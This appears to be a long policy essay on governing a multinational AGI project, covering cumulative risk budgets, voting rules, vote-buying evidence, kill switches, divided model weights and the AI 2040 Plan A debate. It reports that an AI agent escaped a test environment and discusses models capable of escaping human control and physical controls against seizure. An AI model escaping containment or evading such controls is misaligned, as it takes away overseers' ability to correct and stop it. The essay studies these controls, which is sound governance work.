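The project could continue with reversible work, and in May 2022 it lowered the first section into place. Later that year it announced that the uneven edges needed repair and that cooling pipes on the machine's thermal shields had cracked. In 2023 it lifted the section out. Managers revised the assembly plan and how they would present safety evidence to the regulator. By 2025, repaired sections were going back into the pit. Under the schedule managers proposed in 2024, research will begin in 2034, about nine years later than the previous target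 for first operation. Much of that delay came from the defects, the pandemic and design changes, so ASN was not responsible for all of it.

ITER's regulator did better than the American regulator that let a damaged reactor at Davis-Besse keep running. It held up a prestigious international project even though its own government had competed to host it. It was also sensible to stop the project before an irreversible step. An AGI project could do the same by requiring consent before a model gets internet access or its developers copy it to another site.

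But ASN had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It could compare ITER with established radiation limits and welding standards, and engineers could measure how far an edge was misaligned. ITER also had no rival about to finish a more dangerous reactor, so waiting mainly delayed the project and raised its costs.

### Data centres in several countries

ITER is in one place, so it is obvious whose regulator is in charge. An AGI project might have data centres in several member states, and developers can already split one training run between distant sites. If each host could keep its own site out of a run, the effect of a refusal would depend on whether the project could do without that site.

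Suppose Members 2, 5 and 8 each host a data centre, each host's regulator accepts the same level of risk as its government, and the nine members set a limit of 1% by majority. If a training run needs all three sites, Member 2 can stop any run with a risk above 0.2%, so the three hosts have a unanimity rule among themselves. If any one site is enough, Member 2's refusal only moves the run to Member 5 or Member 8, and the limit stays at 1%.

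Cautious governments would therefore want to host equipment the project couldn't replace, while those willing to accept more risk would want spare capacity in countries with lenient regulators. By choosing where to build, members would in effect also choose a risk limit. The country with the most computing power, currently the United States, would have an advantage in the contest over sites.

A host's veto would also weaken once training finished. A regulator in Canada could switch off a Canadian data centre, but the model could keep running in Texas if the project had already copied it there. For the veto to cover deployment, the members would have to agree that one host's refusal binds every site. Members without a data centre and countries outside the project would still have no veto.

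## How accepted risk adds up over repeated steps

Each limit found for the nine-member project applies to a single step, but building AGI would take many. A government that accepts a 1% risk at each step may end up accepting a total risk it would have refused at the outset.

If every step carries a risk *r*, the chance of getting through one step safely is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The total risk of catastrophe is therefore

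1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the limits that different voting rules produced from the nine governments' tolerances.

| Needed to go ahead | Limit per step | Total over ten steps | Total over twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine members | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Six of nine | 0.8% | 7.7% | 14.8% |
| Five of nine | 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| Two thirds of votes, Member 8 holding 52% | 2% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
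| Simple majority of votes, Member 8 holding 52% | 5% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Members can also set a limit on total risk and work out how much they can accept at each step. To keep the total over ten steps to no more than 1%, they can accept about 0.1% per step, and in this example only unanimity is that strict. A 10% limit would allow just over 1% per step.

The formula assumes that every step carries exactly the maximum risk allowed. If the limit were 1% but the average step carried half that, ten steps would add up to 4.9%. The formula also assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose a safety argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument means a 10% chance of catastrophe at each step. Each step then carries a risk of about 1%. Ten steps with ten separate arguments have a total risk of 9.6%. If all ten rely on the same argument, the total is only 6.5%, because that argument,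 if sound, holds for every step.

### Whether the benefits add up too

A total risk of 9.6% may be acceptable. Member 5 tolerates a 1% risk because it values success 10 units above waiting and catastrophe 1,000 units below success. If each of the ten steps brought a separate gain of 10 units, such as a new set of medicines, the ten gains would roughly balance the ten risks.

But suppose there is only one prize, worth 100, and it comes after the tenth step. Member 5 should then refuse the programme, because the ten steps together are worth about 0.904 × 100 − 0.096 × 900, or 4, to it, while waiting is worth 90. Yet if it looked only at the risk of the next step and counted the full prize each time, it would approve all ten. With AGI, the benefits would probably come partly along the way and partly at the end, since each new model is useful but many governments would join mainly for what the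 last ones could do. Before the first vote, members should therefore ask how many steps they expect to take and when the benefits will arrive.

### Limits per step, per month and for the whole project

A limit per step is easy to apply but depends on what counts as a step. A training run with a 3% risk would exceed a 1% limit, but it might pass if developers split it into three stages of 1% each. Adding checkpoints can also increase the total risk allowed. If each model needs four votes, ten models need forty, and forty approvals at 1% each give a total risk of 33%. A limit per step also doesn't cover the risk from models already in use, because nobody votes on whether to run them for another month.

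A monthly limit can cover that danger. The AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1% per company per month is an average, and the group expects that the maximum would have to be higher in the later, more dangerous months. What the ceiling allows in total depends on how long development takes and how many developers there are:

| Time spent at 1% a month | One joint project | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
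| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |

Under a monthly limit, a slower project can therefore take more risk in total. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much slower path, in which the US and China reach an agreement in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. At 1% a month, the total risk over those eleven years would be more than 70% even for a single project, so a limit designed for a short race would be far too high for a long agreement. Developers could also comply by stretching out a dangerous run. A run with a 5% risk would exceed the limit if it took one month but not if it took six.

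Gan's scenario of risk ceilings shows how loose a monthly limit can be. The ceiling for three companies together is about 4.8% a month, and development can last up to 30 months, so the ceiling only keeps the total risk below about 77%. The plan that leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe stays far below that because it reaches the ceiling only at the end.

Gan notes that a limit on cumulative risk would control the total directly. A project could set a lifetime risk budget of, say, 1%, subtract the estimated risk of each step and each month of running its models, and wait once nothing was left. Members could use 0.5% on one unusually valuable step and 0.05% on each of ten others. Splitting a step or stretching it out wouldn't get around the limit, because its whole risk would still be subtracted.

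If every risk estimate were ten times too low, a lifetime budget of 1% would allow a real risk of about 10%. The first few votes could also use up most of the budget, leaving little for later members. Adding a limit per step would prevent this second problem, and the combination seems better than either rule alone.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

Another option is to require new safeguards each time AI reaches a higher level of capability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this in *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026). They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Passing each threshold would require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026). The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities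 improved.

The two suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, but don't say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment.

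If the project allowed a certain amount of risk for each fixed gain on a shared measure of capability, developers couldn't be allowed more risk just by redefining a step. But equal gains on a measure such as text prediction may not be equally dangerous, so the project would need to check the thresholds against what the models can do.

The proposal doesn't cap the number of thresholds, so total risk can keep growing. If passing each one carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would reach about 50% after 69 thresholds. Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits, which is too harsh if governments or companies agree on a first threshold and enforce it.

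*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and has delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. These delays might lower the risk of a step, but neither sets a maximum risk for one step or for all steps combined.

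### Why the limit might rise

The calculations so far keep each government's risk tolerance fixed. It would probably change during the project, and several pressures would raise it.

A government that has paid $50 billion towards a project may find it hard to stop before the last step. The money can't be recovered whether or not the project continues, so it doesn't appear in the tolerance formula and shouldn't affect the vote. But a minister who had defended the spending might accept a 3% risk of catastrophe to avoid explaining why the country had nothing to show for it.

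Members might also mistake past success for proof of safety. Nine steps without a catastrophe are only weak evidence, because a project that took a 5% risk at each step would still have a 63% chance of getting through all nine. In the example of the shared safety argument, nine safe steps would cut the chance that the argument is flawed from 10% to about 4%, and the risk of the tenth step from 1% to about 0.4%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the calculation assumes the tenth model is no more dangerous than the others. If it is the first one capable of escaping human control, the earlier successes may be little evidence that it is safe.

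Even a government that reasons carefully can come to accept more risk at each step as the prize gets closer. Suppose Member 5 will accept a total risk of 1% to reach the prize, and before each vote it divides that 1% equally among the remaining steps. It accepts 0.1% at the first of ten steps, 0.2% when five remain, and 1% at the last. Each vote makes sense, since risks the project has survived can no longer hurt anyone. But together the ten steps carry a risk of 2.9%, almost three times what Member 5 was willing to accept at the start. Under a fixed limit of 1% for the whole project, the seventh step would have exceeded the limit.

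Rivals add to the pressure as they catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* also models a joint pause during which both countries' computing power keeps growing. After two years, the country that is behind could catch up in less than six months if it secretly resumed development, compared with 12 months at the start. A government that was comfortable waiting at first might therefore become nervous, even if nobody had cheated. If this lowered Member 5's value of waiting from 90 to 80, its risk tolerance would double to 2%. With the other members unchanged, the majority limit would also rise to 2%, and ten further steps at that limit would carry a total risk of 18.3%.

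### The case for continuing

A government might reasonably accept more steps if each one made the next safer. If the first step carries a 1% risk, and evidence gathered along the way cuts the risk by a fifth each time, ten steps carry a total risk of 4.4%, compared with 9.6% if the risk stayed at 1%. The AI Futures Project makes a related argument for spending extra time late in development rather than early, because more capable models could help with alignment research and governance.

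In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) estimates how much learning might help. Gan models one company over 18 months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The company's computing power doubles every six months. At first, the company uses 50% of it to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

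Half of the danger comes from using capable models and half from advancing to stronger ones. Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the increase in capability, which takes only about three months at full speed. A month of safety research at the original 5% removes about 8% of all later danger, and more computing power speeds this up, with diminishing returns.

If the company continues as it started, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduces it to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two of the 18 months of service. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% to begin with, the same approach reduces it to 14%. Also slowing capability research would lower the chance by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss of service.

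These figures support investing in safety research early, when it can protect every later model, but they are weaker evidence that a project can safely keep going. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement of how much careful regulation would reduce the danger, so the benefit of research is partly assumed. The main version also assumes that knowledge gained from weak models works just as well on strong ones, and that all danger ends when the final model is complete. Even with these assumptions, the 14% risk is far more than most of the nine governments would accept for a whole programme.

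Learning also won't reduce the total risk if the project uses it to take bigger steps. Under a 1% limit on each run, developers who halve the danger of training could attempt a run that would previously have carried a 2% risk. A lifetime budget would discourage this, because any risk they avoided would remain in the budget for later runs.

The other argument for continuing is that waiting can be dangerous. In Gan's scenario, some rules slow development by reserving computing power for customers and safety. If the company learned nothing from safety research, these rules would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer with each dangerous model. Rivals are a more serious concern. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a monthly risk ceiling on the leading country makes that country less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the overall risk to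 the world, because the follower can catch up late in development, when models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project also warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid development if the agreement collapsed.

If the project did not have a monopoly, a risk budget that counted only its own steps would leave out the danger from rivals, and that danger might grow if the project stopped.

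### Who would hold the budget

A risk budget works only if it covers every scaling decision, so a single budget would have to include training, internal use and release, whoever approves them. Under Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, for example, a budget that counted only deployment would let the US keep adding risk through training runs, which it could apparently approve alone.

The risk monitoring team could track the total risk accepted so far, but only the full council of governments should be able to set or change the limit on that total, as with the limit for a single step. The 166 experts surveyed in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The council could at least consult countries outside the project before setting the limit.

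Suppose the nine governments agree on a lifetime risk budget of 1%, and ten steps use it up. Five of them now want to take another step with a 1% risk. If a simple majority can raise the budget, those five will raise it, and they can do the same next time, so the budget does little except add a second vote to each decision. After ten of these 1% steps, the total risk, including the original 1%, would be 10.5%.

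Requiring unanimity to raise the budget would help a lot, but the total might still rise above 1%. Member 1 accepts a 0.1% risk for a single step, so it might agree to one increase of 0.1%, then another. Ten such increases would double the total. To prevent this, the founders could forbid any increase for a fixed number of years, or require a new treaty that each country's parliament must approve. Reducing the budget should be much easier, perhaps with the votes of any three members.

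The project should also refuse to restore any of the risk budget it has used, even if a majority argues after ten safe steps that those steps were less dangerous than estimated. Members can only review the record if no catastrophe has happened, so every past step will look harmless by then. New evidence should change the estimates for future steps, but not the amount already deducted for past ones.

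A rival's progress is a better reason for an increase, since stopping the project might then raise the total risk to the world. The founders could state in advance what evidence would justify an increase, such as inspectors confirming that a developer outside the project had begun a comparable training run. The increase could expire if the rival stopped.

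## Pressure, payments and whether outvoted members would comply

A voting rule limits risk only if the losing side accepts the result. No court or police force could make a powerful government stop a training run, so an outvoted member might ignore the decision. Other members might also pay or threaten a member to change its vote. Either way, the project could accept much more or less risk than its treaty suggests.

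### When a majority decision holds

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model a group of countries with no outside enforcer. The countries vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if every member takes part, such as changing a common tariff. Each action helps some members and hurts others, and no member knows in advance whether it will gain or lose. If an outvoted member refuses to take part, cooperation ends permanently.

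That member therefore compares its loss from complying once with everything it expects to gain from future votes. Let *c* be the loss, *U* the average gain per vote, and *δ* the weight the member gives to the next vote relative to the present one, between 0 and 1. It complies when

*c* ≤ *U* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

A high *δ* means governments are patient and stable, or that votes are frequent. Unanimity doesn't have to meet this condition, because no member has to take part in something it voted against.

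Suppose nine countries are each equally likely to favour or oppose a step, independently of one another, and that if it goes ahead each supporter gains 10 and each opponent loses 10. Under majority rule, each country gains an average of 1.37 per vote, and an outvoted country will accept a loss of 10 only if the discount factor *δ* is at least 0.88. If *δ* is lower, unanimity is the best rule they can sustain, though it yields each country only 0.02 per vote because all nine rarely agree. Requiring seven or eight votes wouldn't help, since an outvoted country would still lose 10 and would gain less from future votes than under majority rule.

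Higher stakes make compliance harder. With *δ* at 0.9, future cooperation is worth 12.3, enough to justify a sacrifice of 10 but not one of 100. Maggi and Morelli find that the best arrangement is sometimes unanimity for sensitive matters and majority rule for technical ones, roughly as in the European Union. According to Forethought's overview of international organisations, early organisations required unanimity because people thought that imposing a decision on a state violated its sovereignty, but technical unions with narrow powers began to accept majority votes in the nineteenth century.

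Scaling decisions are extremely sensitive, and members may have little future cooperation to lose by defying a vote. The model assumes votes continue indefinitely, but a government might think the next system will give whoever controls it a permanent advantage. Even a perfectly patient country in the example would comply only if at least eight more votes lay ahead. If members expected each other to ignore the last few votes, they would also have less reason to respect earlier ones. Majority rule could therefore work well for years and then fail when the scaling decisions are most dangerous.

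### Leaving is easier for bold members

In an AGI project, waiting requires the cooperation of at least every member that could build the system alone. Suppose the nine governments in the earlier example vote on a training run with a 2% risk. Under majority rule, it fails by five votes to four. Member 8 values going ahead at 80 and waiting at 50, so it would gain 30 by leaving and completing the run itself, if it could do so at the same risk. To keep Member 8 in, the others would have to offset that gain with a loss of more than 30 if it left.

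If outvoted members can't be stopped from going ahead alone, waiting requires unanimous agreement among the members able to do so, and the default is to proceed. If only Member 8 has enough computers, the real limit on risk is its 5%, even if the treaty gives every government an equal vote.

A cautious member gains nothing by leaving. Suppose the majority approves a run with a 1% risk over Member 1's objections. If Member 1 stays, its expected benefits and losses cancel out, for a value of zero. If it leaves and the others continue, it faces the same danger without the benefits, for a value of −99. It would therefore stay, even though it considers the run far too dangerous.

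Member 1 would be in a stronger position if the project depended on something it supplied. In its proposal for an Intelsat for AGI, Forethought suggests that other countries could press the US to join by withholding chips or the machines that make them, threatening to supply China instead, or closing their markets to American AI products. They could use the same threats to enforce a vote to wait. But a country that already had its chips could finish a training run before a ban on new chips did much harm.

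Maggi and Morelli expect powerful countries to be the hardest to discipline, because those countries lose least if an organisation breaks up. They suggest that the best workable rule might give only those countries a veto. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) uses a related model of repeated cooperation and finds that the best rule members will obey is weighted voting, with weights that in some cases resemble the distribution of power at the UN. These results help explain why a project might have to give the US a lot of votes, but they give no reason to think the US would choose a safe limit.

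### Evidence that powerful states buy votes

Most of the evidence comes from the UN Security Council. Its five permanent members have vetoes, and its ten temporary members serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately. A resolution needs nine votes, so the permanent members need the support of at least four temporary members.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared the American aid each developing country received while on the council with the aid it received in other years between 1946 and 2001, allowing for worldwide changes and regional trends. A seat brought 59% more aid on average. The increase was nearly 170% in the years when the *New York Times* mentioned the council most, and essentially zero in the years when it mentioned the council least. Countries campaign for seats years ahead, so they could hardly have timed their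 terms for a crisis. Aid also fell almost to its old level after a country left the council.

Those figures fit vote-buying, but they don't include votes. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, objected that donors might be rewarding a country's prominence rather than its votes. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, addressed this by collecting 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 council decisions from 1946 to 2015. When temporary members voted with the US on everything in a given year, their American aid was 42% higher, and their loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank were each 51% higher. Members that disagreed even once saw no significant increase.

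The difference between loyal and disloyal members was statistically significant for American aid and IMF loans, but not for World Bank loans. Dreher and colleagues accept that some other factor might explain both the votes and the money. They controlled for how often each country sided with the US in the UN General Assembly, so general friendliness toward the US probably isn't the whole explanation.

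They also found that friendly governments tended to receive American aid directly, while less friendly ones received loans from international institutions, where voters were less likely to notice American influence. In 1979, when Bangladesh was on the council, its American aid fell but its IMF loan commitments rose from zero to $85 million. Members of an AGI project might also find it hard to tell whether one of them had been paid for a vote.

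Dippel's evidence comes from the International Whaling Commission, where each country has one vote, major decisions need a two-thirds majority, and no country has a veto. Japan leads the side that favours commercial whaling, and the US, the UK and France oppose it. After a country joined the pro-whaling side, its annual aid from Japan rose by about $18 per person, and its annual aid from the three opponents fell by about $19 per person. Some of the cuts began before the country joined, so they may have been a reason for siding with Japan rather than a punishment for it.

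The countries that joined Japan's side included landlocked Mongolia and Mali. Under majority rule, members of an AGI project willing to accept more risk could likewise raise the risk limit by recruiting countries with little interest in AI safety.

A country with a veto can still be influenced. In November 1990 China could have vetoed the UN Security Council resolution that authorised force against Iraq, but it abstained. Dreher and colleagues quote an American congressman who said that the US administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately afterwards. Kuziemko and Werker note that Yemen, a temporary member of the Council, refused to support the resolution and lost American aid.

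Many of the countries in these studies were poor, and the votes rarely concerned their own survival. A development loan would hardly change Canada's or Japan's vote on an AGI training run, but more chips, a larger share of the benefits or a promise of military protection might.

### The price of a veto

Whether a cautious member would still use its veto after such offers depends on how far the risk exceeds its tolerance. At a 0.15% risk, vetoing the run makes Member 1 better off by only 5 and the other eight governments worse off by about 218 in total, so they could easily pay Member 1 enough to change its vote. If they threatened Member 1 instead and it gave in, they would not have to pay it or carry out the threat.

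At a 2% risk, the bolder members would have to pay all of Members 1 to 5 to win approval under unanimity. Those five together gain 332 from waiting, while the bolder members gain only 120 from going ahead, so they couldn't afford it. Under majority rule they would need just one more vote, and Member 5 would sell its vote for slightly more than 10. Member 8 could pay that alone and still profit, unless the cautious members outbid it. A veto is therefore much harder to buy out than a majority, though it gives little protection when the risk is only just above what its holder would accept.

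Secret ballots would make it harder for a vote buyer to check how the members it paid had voted. Japan proposed them at every meeting of the whaling commission from 2001 to 2006. Secret ballots would be less useful under unanimity, because an approval shows that everyone voted yes.

### Paying for patience

Cautious governments could also pay bold ones to wait. If Member 8 can decide alone, it will choose a run with a 2% risk, but Members 1 to 5 could compensate it for the 30 it would lose by waiting. They could also compensate Members 7 and 9, who would lose 10 and 80, and still be 212 better off in total.

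If members could make any payment they liked and always kept their promises, the voting rule would affect only who paid whom. This is a version of the Coase theorem. Members would go ahead whenever their combined gains exceeded their combined losses, which in this example means at any risk up to about 1.1%. That limit is almost eleven times higher than under unanimity without payments, and almost five times lower than if Member 8 decided alone without payments.

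Real governments would probably pay much less for waiting than the calculation suggests. Member 1 puts a large value on waiting because it counts future generations, but it can't collect taxes from them. A poor member might sell its veto because it badly needs the money, even if it considers the run very dangerous. And a bargain among the members could leave out everyone else exposed to the risk.

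Maggi and Morelli add that payments make majority decisions easier to sustain but aren't always enough, because a government can break a promise to pay just as it can break a promise to wait. Some members might also misrepresent what they want in order to collect compensation. Paying in advance doesn't help, since the recipient could take the money and then defect. Members that wanted to buy a year's delay should therefore pay in instalments, each due only after inspectors confirmed that the run hadn't started.

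### Kill switches and divided weights

Physical controls could reduce the need for trust by preventing a member from going ahead alone. Under Forethought's proposal, half of the project's data centres would be in the US and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the founders would also divide the encrypted model weights so that decrypting them required two thirds of the founders to agree. Forethought wants the kill switches and the divided weights to guard against the US seizing the data centres once the project has created AGI. The accompanying draft treaty mentions neither safeguard, though the founders would need the treaty to guarantee their access to the kill switches.

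These controls don't match members' voting shares. Forethought doesn't specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone, or whether the switch would work on data centres in other countries. If any one founder could shut down every site, a run could continue only as long as all nine allowed it, even if the US had approved it with its 52% of the vote. The table shows the limits for the nine-member example, with Member 8 standing in for the US.

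| Control | Whose agreement the project needs | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on a training run | Member 8 alone | 5% |
| Vote on deployment under the draft treaty | Two thirds of votes | 2% |
| Divided weights | Any six of nine founders | 0.8% |
| Kill switch that any founder can use alone | All nine founders | 0.1% |

Dividing the weights would thus restore the test of six founders out of nine that the draft treaty leaves out. The formal rules let the US block any decision, but dividing the weights would also let six other founders combine their parts and run the model on computers outside the US. An American government would probably notice this and demand that decryption also require its consent.

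Divided weights wouldn't stop a new training run, because a model trained from scratch has no finished weights to unlock. The founders would have to rely on the kill switches to stop training. Divided weights also offer less protection after the first authorised use, when whoever runs the computers might be able to copy the decrypted model.

A founder might hesitate to use a switch if it expected retaliation. If the other governments would impose a penalty of 50 on Member 1 for shutting down a run, Member 1 would accept a risk of up to 0.6%, six times its usual tolerance. The switch would still limit the risk, since without it the run could go ahead at a risk of 5%.

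The switches could also provoke the conflict they are supposed to prevent. Friedman makes this objection to a related plan for deliberately vulnerable data centres in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He thinks such data centres could invite seizure, sabotage or rapid destruction during a false alarm. The US might disconnect a switch on its own territory if it expected an ally to use it. False alarms would be a problem even among allies. If each of nine founders had a 1% chance per year of shutting the project down by mistake, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be almost 9% a year.

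A switch that cut the power for thirty days would be better than one that destroyed the chips, because mistakes would do less harm and a worried government would be more willing to use it. The founders could then require several governments to agree before anyone did permanent damage.

### The dispute over AI 2040: Plan A

A plan can also rely on physical threats without a voting rule. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and China agree to slow down. All AI research becomes public, and each country gains the ability to destroy the other's AI computers, though it would lose its own by doing so, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Dozens of companies continue developing AI, so the plan isn't a joint project, but governments still have to agree on which kinds of training are too dangerous.

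*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan doesn't explain how they would reach that agreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. More generally, countries ban whatever a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

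The critic argues that agreements exist to replace this kind of contest with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Governments might refuse to put their economies at a rival's mercy until they know how they would settle disputes. There is also little reason to expect the side with more bargaining power to be right about safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, replied that they had debated how much structure to include and still thought they had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose something better than power politics and offered to adopt it if it worked. He also argued that public research and mutual vulnerability would improve significantly on the present, even if governments had to muddle through each dispute.

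The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but a warning about dangerous AI would depend on experts who often disagree. A government might also destroy its rival's computers for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because its own economy depended less on such computers.

The critic is right that this is a serious gap, because the plan doesn't explain why bargaining would produce the careful decisions that the scenario describes. The gap also makes the deal more likely to collapse, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, another discussion of the plan, describes a breakdown as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret AI projects. But the critic doesn't show that a formal voting rule would fix this. With only two governments, majority rule is the same as unanimity, and if more countries joined,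 Maggi and Morelli's model suggests that the US or China might ignore a vote it lost.

Kokotajlo's comparison with the present is plausible, since governments can't argue about dangerous research they don't know exists. But it shows only that the deal would help if governments signed and followed it. It doesn't address the objection that they might not sign, or show that the deal would make them cautious enough.

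He invites suggestions for a better design, and at least a partial answer is for the two governments to agree in advance that a disputed training method stays banned until both approve it. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar rule, which requires both countries' inspectors to approve a monitored run. The Chinese company would then have to wait while the presidents argued. Either government could still break the agreement, but public research would make a breach easier to spot.
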